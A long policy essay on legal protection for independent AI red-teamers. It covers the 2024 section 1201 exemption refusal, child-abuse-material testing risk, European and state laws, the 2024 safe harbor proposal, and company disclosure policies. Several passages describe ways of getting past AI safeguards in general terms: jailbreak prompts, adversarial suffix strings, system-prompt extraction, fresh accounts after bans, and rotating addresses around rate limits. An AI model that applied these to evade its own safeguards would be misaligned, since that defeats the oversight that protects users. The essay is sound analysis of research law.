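In 2023, Jonathan Weiss, an individual petitioner, asked for an exemption to circumvent access controls on generative AI models to research their biases. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records that HackerOne, the policy group OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, which represents security interests, wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs, including discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement. A group of academics led by Kevin Klyman joined them and proposed the term "trustworthiness" research. Klyman and Shayne Longpre, the first author of the 2024 safe harbor paper, spoke for the academics when both groups met with the Office in August 2024. According to the Hacking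 Policy Council's memorandum of the meeting, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the supporters stressed that the exemption should not be limited to security or safety.

The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to the Office about the value of such research. The opponents were an association of app developers, the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of creative industries. The disc licensors objected that manufacturers were already putting AI into disc players and televisions, so an exemption for "AI systems" could also allow people to break the discs' encryption. The creative industries' lawyer pointed out at the hearing that an exemption would not help a researcher worried about breaking a service's terms, because the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract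 liability."

That argument prevailed. Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, praised the research and found that it probably infringed no copyright, but in October 2024 she recommended refusing the exemption. She concluded from the evidence before her that the obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, which lifting section 1201 would not change. The Librarian of Congress followed her recommendation.

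### Which testing techniques the Register examined

The supporters had described three kinds of barrier that a tester might need to get past, and Perlmutter took each in turn.

*Accounts.* A banned researcher may open a new account with another credit card and phone number, or borrow a colleague's. A login system controls access to a work, so a researcher who broke into one through a back door could violate section 1201. But most district courts that have considered the question hold that a person who enters a valid password has not circumvented the system, even if the owner never allowed that person to use it, because the system worked as intended. Perlmutter concluded that section 1201 does not cover opening new accounts or using accounts in breach of the terms, though she said she did not approve of the conduct.

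*Rate limits.* Companies cap how many requests a user can send in a given period. Testers may spread out their requests with a script that waits longer after each error message, known as backoff. Perlmutter regarded this as closer to compliance than to evasion, and noted that OpenAI's documentation explained how to do it. Testers may also send requests from changing internet addresses. She found that this probably falls outside the section as well, though she called the evidence thin. A rate limit requires users to refrain from doing something, whereas the statute describes a control that grants access when someone supplies information.

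*Guardrails* include filters that screen prompts and answers, hidden instructions that a company adds to each prompt, and training that makes a model less likely to produce objectionable text. None of them keeps the user out. A nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through, and the user reaches the same system whether or not the model refuses a question. Perlmutter also doubted that a jailbreak prompt counts as circumvention, since the system processes it like any other prompt. The attack in the evidence that most resembled traditional lock-breaking adds a string of seemingly random text to a forbidden request, but she was not convinced that it bypassed the model's training any more than a cleverly worded question did. She thought a claim over fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on new data, would also face difficulty, because researchers had shown that harmless fine-tuning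 can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

Section 1201 protects access to copyrighted works, and Perlmutter was also unsure, more fundamentally, whether someone who chats with a hosted model gains access to one. The model may not qualify for copyright, and the user may deal only with an intermediate program that passes messages back and forth.

The medicine tester looks safe under section 1201. She logs in with her own password and asks ordinary questions, and if she used a script, it could wait between requests. Even the more aggressive version of her study, in which she hunts for misleading prompts that make the dangerous advice more frequent, looks safe. The Register's analysis does not bind a court and covers only the conduct the supporters had described, so a company could still bring a claim, but it would have to argue against the Register's conclusions.

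### Why the evidence failed to persuade her

The supporters argued that fear of section 1201 deters researchers even if no company ever sues. Perlmutter did not demand proof of lawsuits or threatening letters, but she wanted an example of research abandoned because of the law. The examples she received involved suspended or banned accounts. One team cut short its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, after repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions, but did not say it would have bypassed them if the law had allowed it. Reid Southen, whom Midjourney had banned repeatedly, opened two more accounts and finished his project. There was no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with section 1201, and Perlmutter wanted to know how the hundreds of dollars he lost compared with an ordinary research budget.

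She also cited the supporters' own papers against them. The academics had written that the risk of losing an account "by itself" may dissuade researchers, and Longpre and colleagues had warned in their safe harbor paper that legal protection would not stop suspensions. OpenAI's accusation against the *Times* did not help the supporters either, because the Copyright Office found it vague and saw no clear link to section 1201.

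Her standard was demanding, and chilling effects are hard to document because researchers have little reason to announce the studies they decide not to run. Still, her conclusion about this particular law seems right. She could point to several teams that had published jailbreak studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reporting any legal trouble. She also worried that a needless exemption would do harm by implying that every test outside its wording was illegal.

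### Where NTIA disagreed

The law requires the Register to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, which supported the exemption. NTIA agreed with her that new accounts and the usual ways around rate limits fall outside section 1201, but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. Companies train their models not to reveal the hidden instructions known as the system prompt, and NTIA thought that a researcher who got a model to reveal them would be circumventing an access control. It also gave weight to academics who said that section 1201 discouraged them apart from the risk to their accounts, and reasoned that breaking a user agreement may have milder consequences for a researcher than violating a federal statute.

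NTIA's argument has some force on that narrow point. A system prompt resembles a locked work more closely than a forbidden answer does, because someone wrote it, the model refuses to reveal it, and the jailbreak's only purpose is to extract it. A tester who publishes a leaked system prompt probably takes a greater risk under section 1201 than one who publishes a dangerous reply.

NTIA and Perlmutter both saw that the supporters' draft could not work as written. It allowed testing only on a lawfully acquired device or with the system operator's permission, and a tester who has the operator's permission needs no exemption. NTIA proposed dropping this condition. Perlmutter replied that doing so would be a dramatic expansion, since earlier exemptions covered people working on copies or devices they had lawfully obtained. Without the condition, she would have had to consider the risk of abuse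 and the cost to companies of processing large numbers of unauthorized queries, which could make it harder for them to offer cheap or free services.

As a fallback, NTIA asked the Register of Copyrights to read the existing exemption for security research as covering at least some of this work, arguing that a biased or discriminatory output might itself be a security flaw. She declined because no one had petitioned to expand that exemption and the evidence concerned a different activity. The exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission, which would have excluded most of the testers.

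### After the refusal

Supporters of the exemption welcomed parts of the decision. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, called the reasoning "actually good news" because the Office had made clear that common AI research techniques alone do not violate section 1201. HackerOne, in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, said the ruling reduced legal risk but regretted that it gave less than the full protection the company had sought. Suzanne Wilson, the Office's general counsel, told Law360, in *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, that the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself and that section 1201 is "a pretty technical statute." Perlmutter had suggested that Congress might want to act.

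NTIA observed afterward that the process could not take up new problems before 2027 at the earliest. The 2027 proceeding is now under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for new exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Office sorted them into ten classes. The Office's summary identifies only one class by number and subject, Class 8 on device repair, so it does not show whether anyone has petitioned again on behalf of AI researchers. Supporters of any new exemption have until 7 December 2026 to file evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have contested, so the protection for security research looks likely to last until October 2030.

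### Sexual images of children

The Hacking Policy Council's list of things a tester might check included whether someone can manipulate a generative system into producing synthetic child abuse material. Testers have an obvious reason to check this in an image generator, but the test carries the most serious legal risk of any, and a copyright exemption would not have reduced that risk.

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute, receive or possess sexual images of children. The definition includes computer-generated images that a viewer could not distinguish from pictures of a real child, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. A tester's good motive is no defense. The prosecutor must still prove that the defendant knew what the material was, so this is not strict liability, although people in the field often call it that. The possession statute offers only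 a narrow defense, for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them.

The habits of a careful tester therefore become legally risky. The medicine tester ought to save every conversation, repeat the test until she knows how often the failure occurs, and send the developer enough examples to reproduce it. Someone who did the same with an image generator and got such pictures would possess them and, by sending them, distribute them. Just getting the generator to produce them may be a crime. The 2022 charging policy does not protect the tester, since it covers only the CFAA, and a company's promise not to sue does not bind prosecutors.

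The law is less settled for pictures that involve no real child. The Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on virtual images in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), and Congress then wrote narrower provisions aimed partly at obscene images. In February 2025, in *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge that a man had privately possessed obscene AI-generated images but let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. The government appealed. Testers would be unwise to rely on these rulings, since they often can't know whether a model has reproduced a real child's face.

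In November 2025 the British government proposed a different approach in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. Authorized testers would not be committing an offense, but an independent researcher working without authorization could still be prosecuted.

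### Britain and the European Union

Britain had no general defense for good-faith testers at the end of 2025. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer an offense whatever the motive, and security researchers have campaigned for years to change it. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within agreed safeguards.

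Within the European Union, protection depends on the country. The preamble to the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity (2022) encourages governments to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but does not require either. Belgium has gone further than most. Since February 2023 it has protected people who probe systems without permission if they intend no harm, go no further than necessary, and report what they find to the organization and the national cybersecurity center. They also need the center's agreement before they publish. Portugal added a similar exception to its cybercrime law in December 2025. It excludes methods such as phishing and denial-of-service attacks, and requires researchers to report promptly and seek no profit beyond their ordinary pay. Germany's Justice Ministry published a draft exemption in November 2024, the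 same week the governing coalition collapsed, and the draft lapsed.

These rules are about breaking into computers, so they would help a researcher who found a way to steal data through a chatbot. The medicine tester hasn't broken into anything, so she hardly needs them, and they would not protect her if a company sued her for breaching its terms.

### Ten state measures on frontier AI

American states have been writing laws for the developers of the most capable models. disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten such measures from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. All ten regulate large developers, who must take steps such as publishing a safety framework, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and reporting incidents. None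 creates an offense that a researcher could commit, and none contains a safe harbor for good-faith research.

The review nevertheless predicts a drawback for researchers, though it labels this an inference. Michigan's bill and one of the Illinois bills include among their critical risks a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model," meaning a large general-purpose model. This wording does not distinguish a criminal from a security professional whom a client has hired to break into its systems. A developer with a documented duty to reduce that risk has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and most of the measures give it no reason to ask whether the user has permission. California and several other states use narrower language, covering only cases where the model acted without meaningful human oversight. This excludes attacks that a person directs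 by hand, but it could include an automated scanner that a professional runs on a client's network.

The measures are about disasters, with thresholds such as more than 50 or more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary security test comes near them. disclose.io raises this objection itself and replies that developers cannot filter by the size of a hypothetical disaster, so they filter by capability and restrict any skill that could in theory contribute to one. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Developers were refusing requests for offensive hacking before any legislator drafted these bills, as disclose.io acknowledges, and it would be hard to tell how much of any later tightening came from the statutes and how much from the attacks that criminals and AI agents have carried out since.

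Connecticut's law fares best in the review. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds its authorization, and that also damages data or a system or makes them unavailable. A test that the system's owner has authorized is therefore not a cyberattack, and a developer need not plan for it as one. As disclose.io points out, this is only a definition. It does not forbid the developer from treating an authorized test as misuse and closing the tester's account.

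Connecticut's wording helps independent AI testers, who lack authorization, less than it helps security professionals. The medicine tester would still fall outside the definition, because her conversations damage no data and leave the chatbot running normally for everyone else. But the definition would cover a colleague who got an AI agent to delete files on the developer's own servers to show that it could happen.

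## The 2024 proposal for a legal and a technical safe harbor

Most of the legal risk to an independent tester comes from rights that the AI company holds and could choose not to enforce. The company can waive its own terms of service, promise not to sue, and leave the tester's account open. On 5 March 2024, a group of researchers published an open letter asking the leading developers to take these steps, together with the 23-author safe harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend the accounts of people doing it.

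### The letter and the paper

The signatories of an open letter wanted companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney to change their rules, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). More than 100 people had signed by 7 March, including the computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The total later passed 350.

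The signatories asked for legal protection for research on the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI, provided the researcher followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. They also asked for fairer access, with independent reviewers assessing researchers' applications, so that companies would stop choosing their own evaluators and suspending people who followed the rules.

The paper goes into more detail, with model text that a company could copy into its policies, a matching list of duties for researchers, and a way for people to appeal if a company has already suspended their accounts. Both the letter and the March version of the paper use the word "indemnifying", which normally means agreeing to cover someone's losses or legal costs, but the model text doesn't commit a company to pay anything. The abstract of the version that appeared at a machine learning conference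 that July, *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), uses "protecting" instead, which is closer to the proposal.

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, one of whose members co-wrote both documents, gave a further reason to support them. In *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues argue that organizations with safe harbors and disclosure programs can learn how to turn reports of harmful flaws into fixes. Companies would learn this only if they also assigned staff to the reports, which a promise not to sue does not require.

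### Precedents in security and social media

Legal safe harbors were already common in software security. In a vulnerability disclosure policy, a company says which systems people may probe and how to report what they find, and promises not to sue anyone who follows the policy. Longpre and colleagues illustrate the need for this protection with Missouri's 2021 threat to sue a reporter who had pointed out a security flaw in a state website.

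OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors of this kind by early 2024, but like the bug bounties, these mostly covered traditional security problems. They did not protect a researcher who got a chatbot to produce hate speech or misinformation. Longpre and colleagues wanted to extend the protection to research on any flaw, including any output that a company's usage policy forbids.

The other precedent concerns social media. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could collect data automatically and set up research accounts, as long as their investigations served the public interest and respected privacy. Facebook considered the request for months and then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones.

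In 2020 Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University over their browser plug-in, Ad Observer, which collected the advertisements Facebook showed to people who had agreed to share them. When the two declined to disable it, Facebook suspended their accounts, and they also lost access to the tools Facebook offered to researchers. The Institute represents Edelson and McCoy in the dispute, so its account is partisan, though Facebook's refusal to change its terms is not in doubt.

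In January 2022 the Institute proposed a law instead. Under its draft bill, nobody could sue or prosecute a person for collecting public posts or information about advertisements from a platform if the project's purpose was to inform the public about a matter of public concern. The researcher also had to protect users' privacy, avoid misleading them, and put no material burden on the platform's operation.

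The draft protects any project that meets its conditions, regardless of who carries it out. The Institute reasoned that people without formal credentials do much of the useful work, that "journalist" is hard to define, and that a platform or government with the power to define the term could undermine the protection. A researcher would decide at the outset whether a project met the conditions and, if a platform sued, would have to prove to a court that it did.

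Longpre and colleagues took from this proposal the idea of judging researchers by what they do rather than who they are. However, they chose voluntary promises by companies, which need no vote in Congress but cannot bind prosecutors. They also added the technical safe harbor because the Institute's draft lets platforms keep their technical barriers and add new ones.

### What a company would promise

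The model text for the legal safe harbor opens with a promise not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who conducts good-faith research under the company's disclosure policy. The word "threaten" extends the promise to lawyers' letters. The rest of the text deals with the main legal risks one at a time:

- The company will make no claim under the DMCA against people who get past its technical protections.
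- It regards the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws.
- It waives any terms of service or usage policies that would forbid the research, for the limited purpose of that research.
- If someone else sues the researcher, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

The third promise would help the medicine tester most. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing would no longer apply to her, so the company would have no breach of contract to sue over. The fourth promise is the weakest because other parties could still sue. For example, a publisher that objected to a tester's saved copies of its articles could sue regardless of what the AI company said about the tester's motives.

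In return, the researcher accepts duties that come mostly from security research. She must test only the systems the policy lists and promptly report what she finds. She must not invade anyone's privacy, disrupt the service, make it worse for other users or destroy data. If she comes across other people's data, she must stop testing, report the problem at once and delete her copies.

She also keeps the details confidential for an agreed period after reporting, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would be illegal. An embargo is a poor fit for the medicine example, and this one is twice as long as CERT/CC's. A company could agree to a shorter period where secrecy protects nobody, but the model text does not require it to.

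### Who judges good faith, and when

A legal safe harbor needs a way to decide who deserves its protection. Longpre and colleagues leave this decision until after the research, when there is conduct to examine. Reporting the findings to the developer, keeping other people's data private, and publishing the results as a warning are much better evidence of a person's intentions than any prompt they wrote. Because the decision comes afterwards, researchers do not need the company's permission to begin, and the company does not have to vet everyone who might want to test its systems.

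Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not have the final say on whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Anthropic's and Meta's safe harbors both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question to the company. A company with that power could decide, after an embarrassing finding, that the researcher does not qualify for protection. Even if no company ever did so, a cautious researcher would have to plan for the possibility, and would have the most to fear when the flaw was serious.

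Under the proposal, a court would settle disputes, and the researcher would have to be able to justify her actions there. This is fairer than leaving the matter to the company, but the medicine tester would still have to pay a lawyer if a developer claimed that she had broken the policy, and some of the duties, such as not harming the "user experience," are vague enough to argue about. In practice, the company's reluctance to break a public promise would probably help her more than her chances in court. The model text also has no rule for research already under way if the company withdraws its promise.

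### What the promise cannot cover

Longpre and colleagues state that their legal safe harbor would protect researchers only from civil claims. Researchers would still face criminal risks if they tested an image generator or violated section 1201 for commercial gain.

The promise about the CFAA may also give testers some protection from prosecution, since a prosecutor would have difficulty charging someone whose access the company had publicly declared to be authorized. This argument does not extend to sexual images of children, because the law against them does not depend on the company's consent.

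Longpre and colleagues want governments to publish clear guidelines on criminal liability and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own. A statute would give researchers the most secure protection, but a policy statement like the Justice Department's in 2022 would be quicker. They wrote their proposal around US law and acknowledge that other countries may need different terms. Companies might apply different rules depending on a person's location, so two researchers running the same test on the same chatbot could have different protection.

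### Keeping the account open

A company could honor the legal safe harbor and still close the medicine tester's account. The technical safe harbor is meant to prevent this, but it would commit the company only to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers, whereas the legal one would be a flat promise not to sue.

Under the proposal, a company would also commit not to limit research because the results might be against its interests. It would run a research access program with independent, transparent and timely review, and offer a transparent appeal to people whose accounts it had restricted. If it had penalized good-faith research, it would restore the researcher's account.

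How much the company would give up depends on what counts as a penalty. The model text concerns accounts, so a company could keep the filter that blocks a dangerous answer and not ban the researcher who triggered it. But Longpre and colleagues also write of an exemption from moderation. Eight of them, in an announcement on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, include rate limits among the obstacles that a technical safe harbor should address. Without filters and rate limits, a researcher, or someone posing as one, could learn much more than by just keeping an account.

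### Approval by a university or nonprofit

Longpre and colleagues describe two ways to run a technical safe harbor. In one, the company lets trusted outside organizations, such as universities, government bodies and nonprofits, decide which researchers get access. Each organization receives its own API keys, codes that identify a customer's software to the company's servers, and uses them to give its researchers access. The company can trace any misuse to a key, and the organization that holds the key is responsible for the misuse.

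The proposal would start with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program through which AI developers already give researchers computing credits. NAIRR could help choose the partners, which would include foreign universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons. The University of Michigan has served as a similar intermediary for Meta, giving independent researchers access to data on the company's social media users.

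The weak point is the choice of partners. A company could approve a few friendly organizations and leave out its critics, so that little of the research would be independent. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and would rely on NAIRR to keep the list broad. This would help, but NAIRR depends partly on donations from the same companies, so it may struggle to insist on a partner that a donor dislikes.

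Social media companies have also weakened research programs without excluding anyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2022 paper describes Social Science One, a partnership that was supposed to give vetted researchers data that Facebook had never shared. The first data took almost two years to arrive, several funders left, and Facebook later admitted that the data contained major errors. Facebook also owned CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts attracted the most activity. After journalists used it for a series of critical stories, the company broke up the team that built it. An AI developer could similarly weaken a researcher program by giving participants slow service or an outdated model.

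A partner organization that answers for everything its researchers do with a key will also be tempted to refuse the projects most likely to set off an alarm, which are often the ones worth doing. The medicine tester has a different problem. She wants to know what the ordinary chatbot tells patients, but if her key connects her to the model without the company's consumer instructions and filters, she may be testing a version that no patient uses.

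### Appeals after a suspension

Longpre and colleagues suggest a transparent appeals process for companies unwilling to share control over access. The company would publish the criteria for its decisions and their outcomes. Ideally, an independent reviewer, perhaps from one of the NAIRR partners, would hear the appeals. Other researchers could then see whether a company was rejecting legitimate work and collectively put pressure on it.

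An appendix to the paper proposes combining appeals with registration. Before testing, researchers would file a form giving their names, API key, institution, timeline, research focus, and the forbidden topics they expect to raise. If the company's systems later flagged an account, staff would look for a form and could suspend the account if they found none. Otherwise, they would check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the violations match the stated topics and dates, and whether there is any evidence that the researcher has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing without notice.

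A company that still has concerns after these checks may suspend the account, but it must explain its reasons to the researcher's institution or supervisor. The researcher can then appeal, and the company can ask the head of the department whether the institution stands behind the work. The suggested deadline is about 30 days.

A tester can appeal only after a suspension has interrupted the work, and 30 days is a long interruption. If a developer updated its chatbot in the meantime, the medicine tester could not finish her count on the version she had started with. Registration would reduce the risk of a suspension, but the company would learn in advance who was testing and what they were looking for. A company acting in bad faith could then watch the account or treat it differently from an ordinary user's.

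Registration also suits research on familiar problems better than open-ended exploration. The tester would have had no trouble if she had planned to study medical advice in long conversations. But if she had registered a study of translation errors and then noticed the dangerous advice, her later conversations would no longer have matched her form. Longpre and colleagues do not say how a researcher could amend a registration partway through, though a company could easily allow it.

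### Impostors

The main objection to both safe harbors is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Facebook gave this reason for refusing the Institute's request in 2018. The objection is serious for AI companies because their reviewers often see the same prompts from honest and dishonest users.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, so a company can still act against anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules, even if that person falsely claims good faith. They accept that protecting accounts from suspension requires someone to distinguish researchers from criminals, either in advance or when a suspended user appeals. They think outside organizations can do this, and they expect registration and the right to question a researcher's institution to rule out the vast majority of malicious actors. The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that the law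 already makes such distinctions. US health privacy law, for example, lets medical researchers use very sensitive records under set conditions.

The medicine example shows how much this reply covers. Suppose a man who sells a fake remedy also poses as a patient and talks to the same three chatbots in the same language. He wants persuasive text for his advertisements that tells people to stop taking their medicines. When a developer flags his account, he gives the same explanation as the tester, that he is studying whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice.

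The legal safe harbor clearly does not protect him, because he reported nothing and used the text to harm people. The company can sue him, and a prosecutor can charge him with fraud. The medicine tester keeps her protection because she reported the flaw and waited before publishing.

His account is harder to deal with because, when it is flagged, the company may have only his conversations to go on. If the company uses registration, it will find no form in his name and close the account. It will leave the tester's account open if she works at a university and has filed a form. But if she is a pharmacist who tests chatbots in her spare time, she fails the institutional check, as he does. Reid Southen, who tested Midjourney as an individual, would probably have failed it too. On this point the proposal drops much of the Institute's principle of protecting projects whatever the person's credentials.

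An appeal that didn't require registration would treat the pharmacist more fairly. She could show the reviewer several hundred conversations that vary one detail at a time, a count of the dangerous answers, and her report to the developer. The seller's conversations probably stop once he has text he likes. He could make his story more convincing by reporting one real flaw, which would take little effort. But opening another account is quicker than a 30-day appeal, so few impostors like him are likely to bother appealing.

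The reply is weakest where a single answer could do great harm. If someone gets usable instructions for a weapon, he still has them after he is found to have acted in bad faith. Yet both safe harbors would cover research into every output that a usage policy forbids, without treating such topics separately. A company could keep its filters on for everyone, but an impostor whose account stayed open would still have more attempts to get past them. Requiring advance approval for these topics would be reasonable, as would relying on appeals for most others, including medical advice.

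In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that "safety testing does not entail additional safety risks," because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and secrecy is a poor defense. This is a good argument for letting honest people look for flaws, but it does not answer the worry about impostors, since account bans are partly meant to slow down those adversaries. The original paper is more careful. Its appendix concedes that the proposal needs fuller engagement with counterarguments and more empirical study of the trade-offs, and that companies will want to protect their intellectual property and sensitive data as access widens.

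### From voluntary promises to Congress

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and, in response, extended its legal safe harbor in late January 2024 to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research." Longpre and colleagues thought the exact scope was still unclear.

Other companies were less willing to offer a safe harbor. In July 2023 leading developers had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Klyman and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that few had kept that promise. Some companies supported a safe harbor, but their legal teams were wary of offering one unless they were required to, and several said they would not change their policies until the government made them. Klyman and colleagues based this account on private conversations and did not name the companies.

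Klyman and colleagues asked Congress for two changes. The first concerned a bug bounty that the Defense Department had been instructed to set up for the AI models it was adopting. The bounty covered only security vulnerabilities, and they wanted it to pay for reports of unsafe behavior as well. The second was to include generative AI in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on social media research whose drafters had copied the Knight First Amendment Institute's safe harbor almost word for word. The bill probably did not cover chatbots, because the Institute's draft defines a platform as a service that enables public interactions between users, and a person asking a chatbot a question is not interacting with another user.

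A statute on the Institute's model could bar criminal charges as well as lawsuits, which no company can do by itself. But a developer could still close the medicine tester's account, because the statute would give researchers a defense in court but no right to use the service.

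## What companies have promised testers since 2024

Congress has not passed a safe harbor for AI research, so independent testers in the United States depend on what each company promises. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to some model research in January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators and that company policies often discouraged them. Six people who co-wrote the 2024 proposal also wrote the brief, and they based this finding on their earlier review of seven developers, so it is neither new nor independent evidence. The companies' own documents are a better guide to what a tester can rely on.

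The table compares the 2024 proposal with three later texts. OpenAI states its promises in the November 2025 version of its bug bounty policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* dates from February 2025. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, from January 2026, is standard wording that any company with a program on HackerOne's platform can adopt.

| Point | 2024 proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | HackerOne |
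|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities covered | Research on any flaw, including outputs the usage policy forbids | Security research and "model issues research" | Security research, but not adversarial testing of models | Research on any flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome |
| Who judges good faith | A court, if the two sides disagree | Not stated in the rules | Anthropic alone | Not stated |
| Terms of service | Company waives them for the research | Bounty policy overrides them | No waiver | Limited exemption |
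| Accounts | Reasonable efforts not to penalize, plus an appeal | Not among its listed commitments | No promise | No promise |
| Lawsuits by others | Company vouches for the researcher | Company vouches, in the disclose.io template behind the policy | No promise | Company vouches, if the researcher asks |
| Publication | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | After OpenAI authorizes it, with a 90-day target | After written notice from Anthropic | Not addressed |

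### What testing the promises cover

OpenAI's "model issues" include jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with what a model writes, so the category plausibly includes the medicine tester's work. Researchers report these problems through a separate form and normally receive no payment. The bounty policy takes precedence over OpenAI's other agreements where they conflict, so if the tester follows it, she can argue that it overrides the usage policy's ban on unsolicited safety testing.

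OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the same policy tells researchers to test only systems in scope and puts the content of model answers "strictly out of scope." The policy probably excludes such problems only from payment, since the promise about research on model issues would otherwise have no effect. But the tester would have to rely on her own interpretation of two documents that OpenAI could have made consistent.

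Anthropic's policy is for technical faults such as misconfigured servers. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of answers. Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks and other safety issues, with enough detail to reproduce them, but its promise not to take legal action covers only research that follows the policy. A tester can therefore send Anthropic a report it asked for without being protected by that promise. This matters less for the medicine tester, who has probably not broken Anthropic's terms, than for someone who found a jailbreak. Anthropic's bug bounty rules of 7 May 2026 still exclude model content.

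Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for some jailbreaks, but they choose the participants and the subject. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers accepted participants up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats its filters on a whole set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic supplies. OpenAI (2026) runs private campaigns on topics such as biological risk, and in March it opened a public bounty for safety problems, which excludes most jailbreaks. The announcement of the public bounty does not mention legal protection.

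### Who judges good faith, and when a tester may publish

Longpre and colleagues objected in 2024 that Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The same words appear in Anthropic's 2025 policy and 2026 bounty rules, though Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its guidelines.

Some of those guidelines suit security research better than AI testing. Researchers must not "download, or otherwise retain any data that you collect," and must avoid tools that generate substantial traffic. The first rule makes sense for customer records exposed in a poorly secured database, but taken literally, it would also stop testers from keeping the chatbot's answers, which are their evidence. Several hundred automated conversations might break the second rule, though it is unclear how much traffic a company of Anthropic's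 size would consider substantial.

Both companies also have more control over publication than the 2024 proposal would give them. OpenAI requires researchers to keep vulnerability details confidential until its security team authorizes their release, and 90 days is only its target for doing so. Anthropic asks researchers to stay silent until it gives written notice and sets no deadline, although it says it fully supports their right to publish. Neither policy covers what a researcher may do if the company never replies, a problem CERT/CC avoids by setting a fixed deadline.

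The confidentiality rules may not apply to the medicine tester, because they refer to vulnerabilities and neither company treats her finding as one. If they do apply, she would have to choose between warning patients and keeping her protection. When a flaw affects several companies, Anthropic asks researchers to report it separately to each one and says it will never try to restrict reports about other services. She could therefore write to the other two developers about their own chatbots without waiting for Anthropic's permission.

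Neither company has publicly promised to keep a tester's account open. Anthropic requires bounty participants to use an email address issued by HackerOne and to label their requests with their HackerOne name. Its staff could use these labels to recognize a tester before closing an account, much as they could with the registration form that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The label goes in the technical information sent with a request, so someone using the ordinary chat window could not easily add it.

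Anthropic partly answers a question the 2024 proposal left open, which is what happens when a company changes its policy. Vulnerabilities already disclosed remain subject to the policy in force when they were disclosed, but a researcher who was still testing when the policy changed would have no such assurance.

### HackerOne's standard wording, clause by clause

A company that adopts HackerOne's statement declares good-faith AI research to be authorized activity, which helps the researcher under the CFAA. The protection applies only if the research concerns an AI system that the company owns or controls and the researcher reports it while the company's program is active. It is unclear whether the protection covers someone who tests a system, finds nothing and reports nothing.

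The company then makes three promises:

- It exempts the research, "on a limited basis," from any terms of service or usage policy that would interfere with it.
- It will not take legal action against the researcher or report her, even if she bypassed technical protections, which is the conduct that section 1201 covers.
- If someone else takes her to court, it will make known that she acted in good faith, provided she asks and it has the information.

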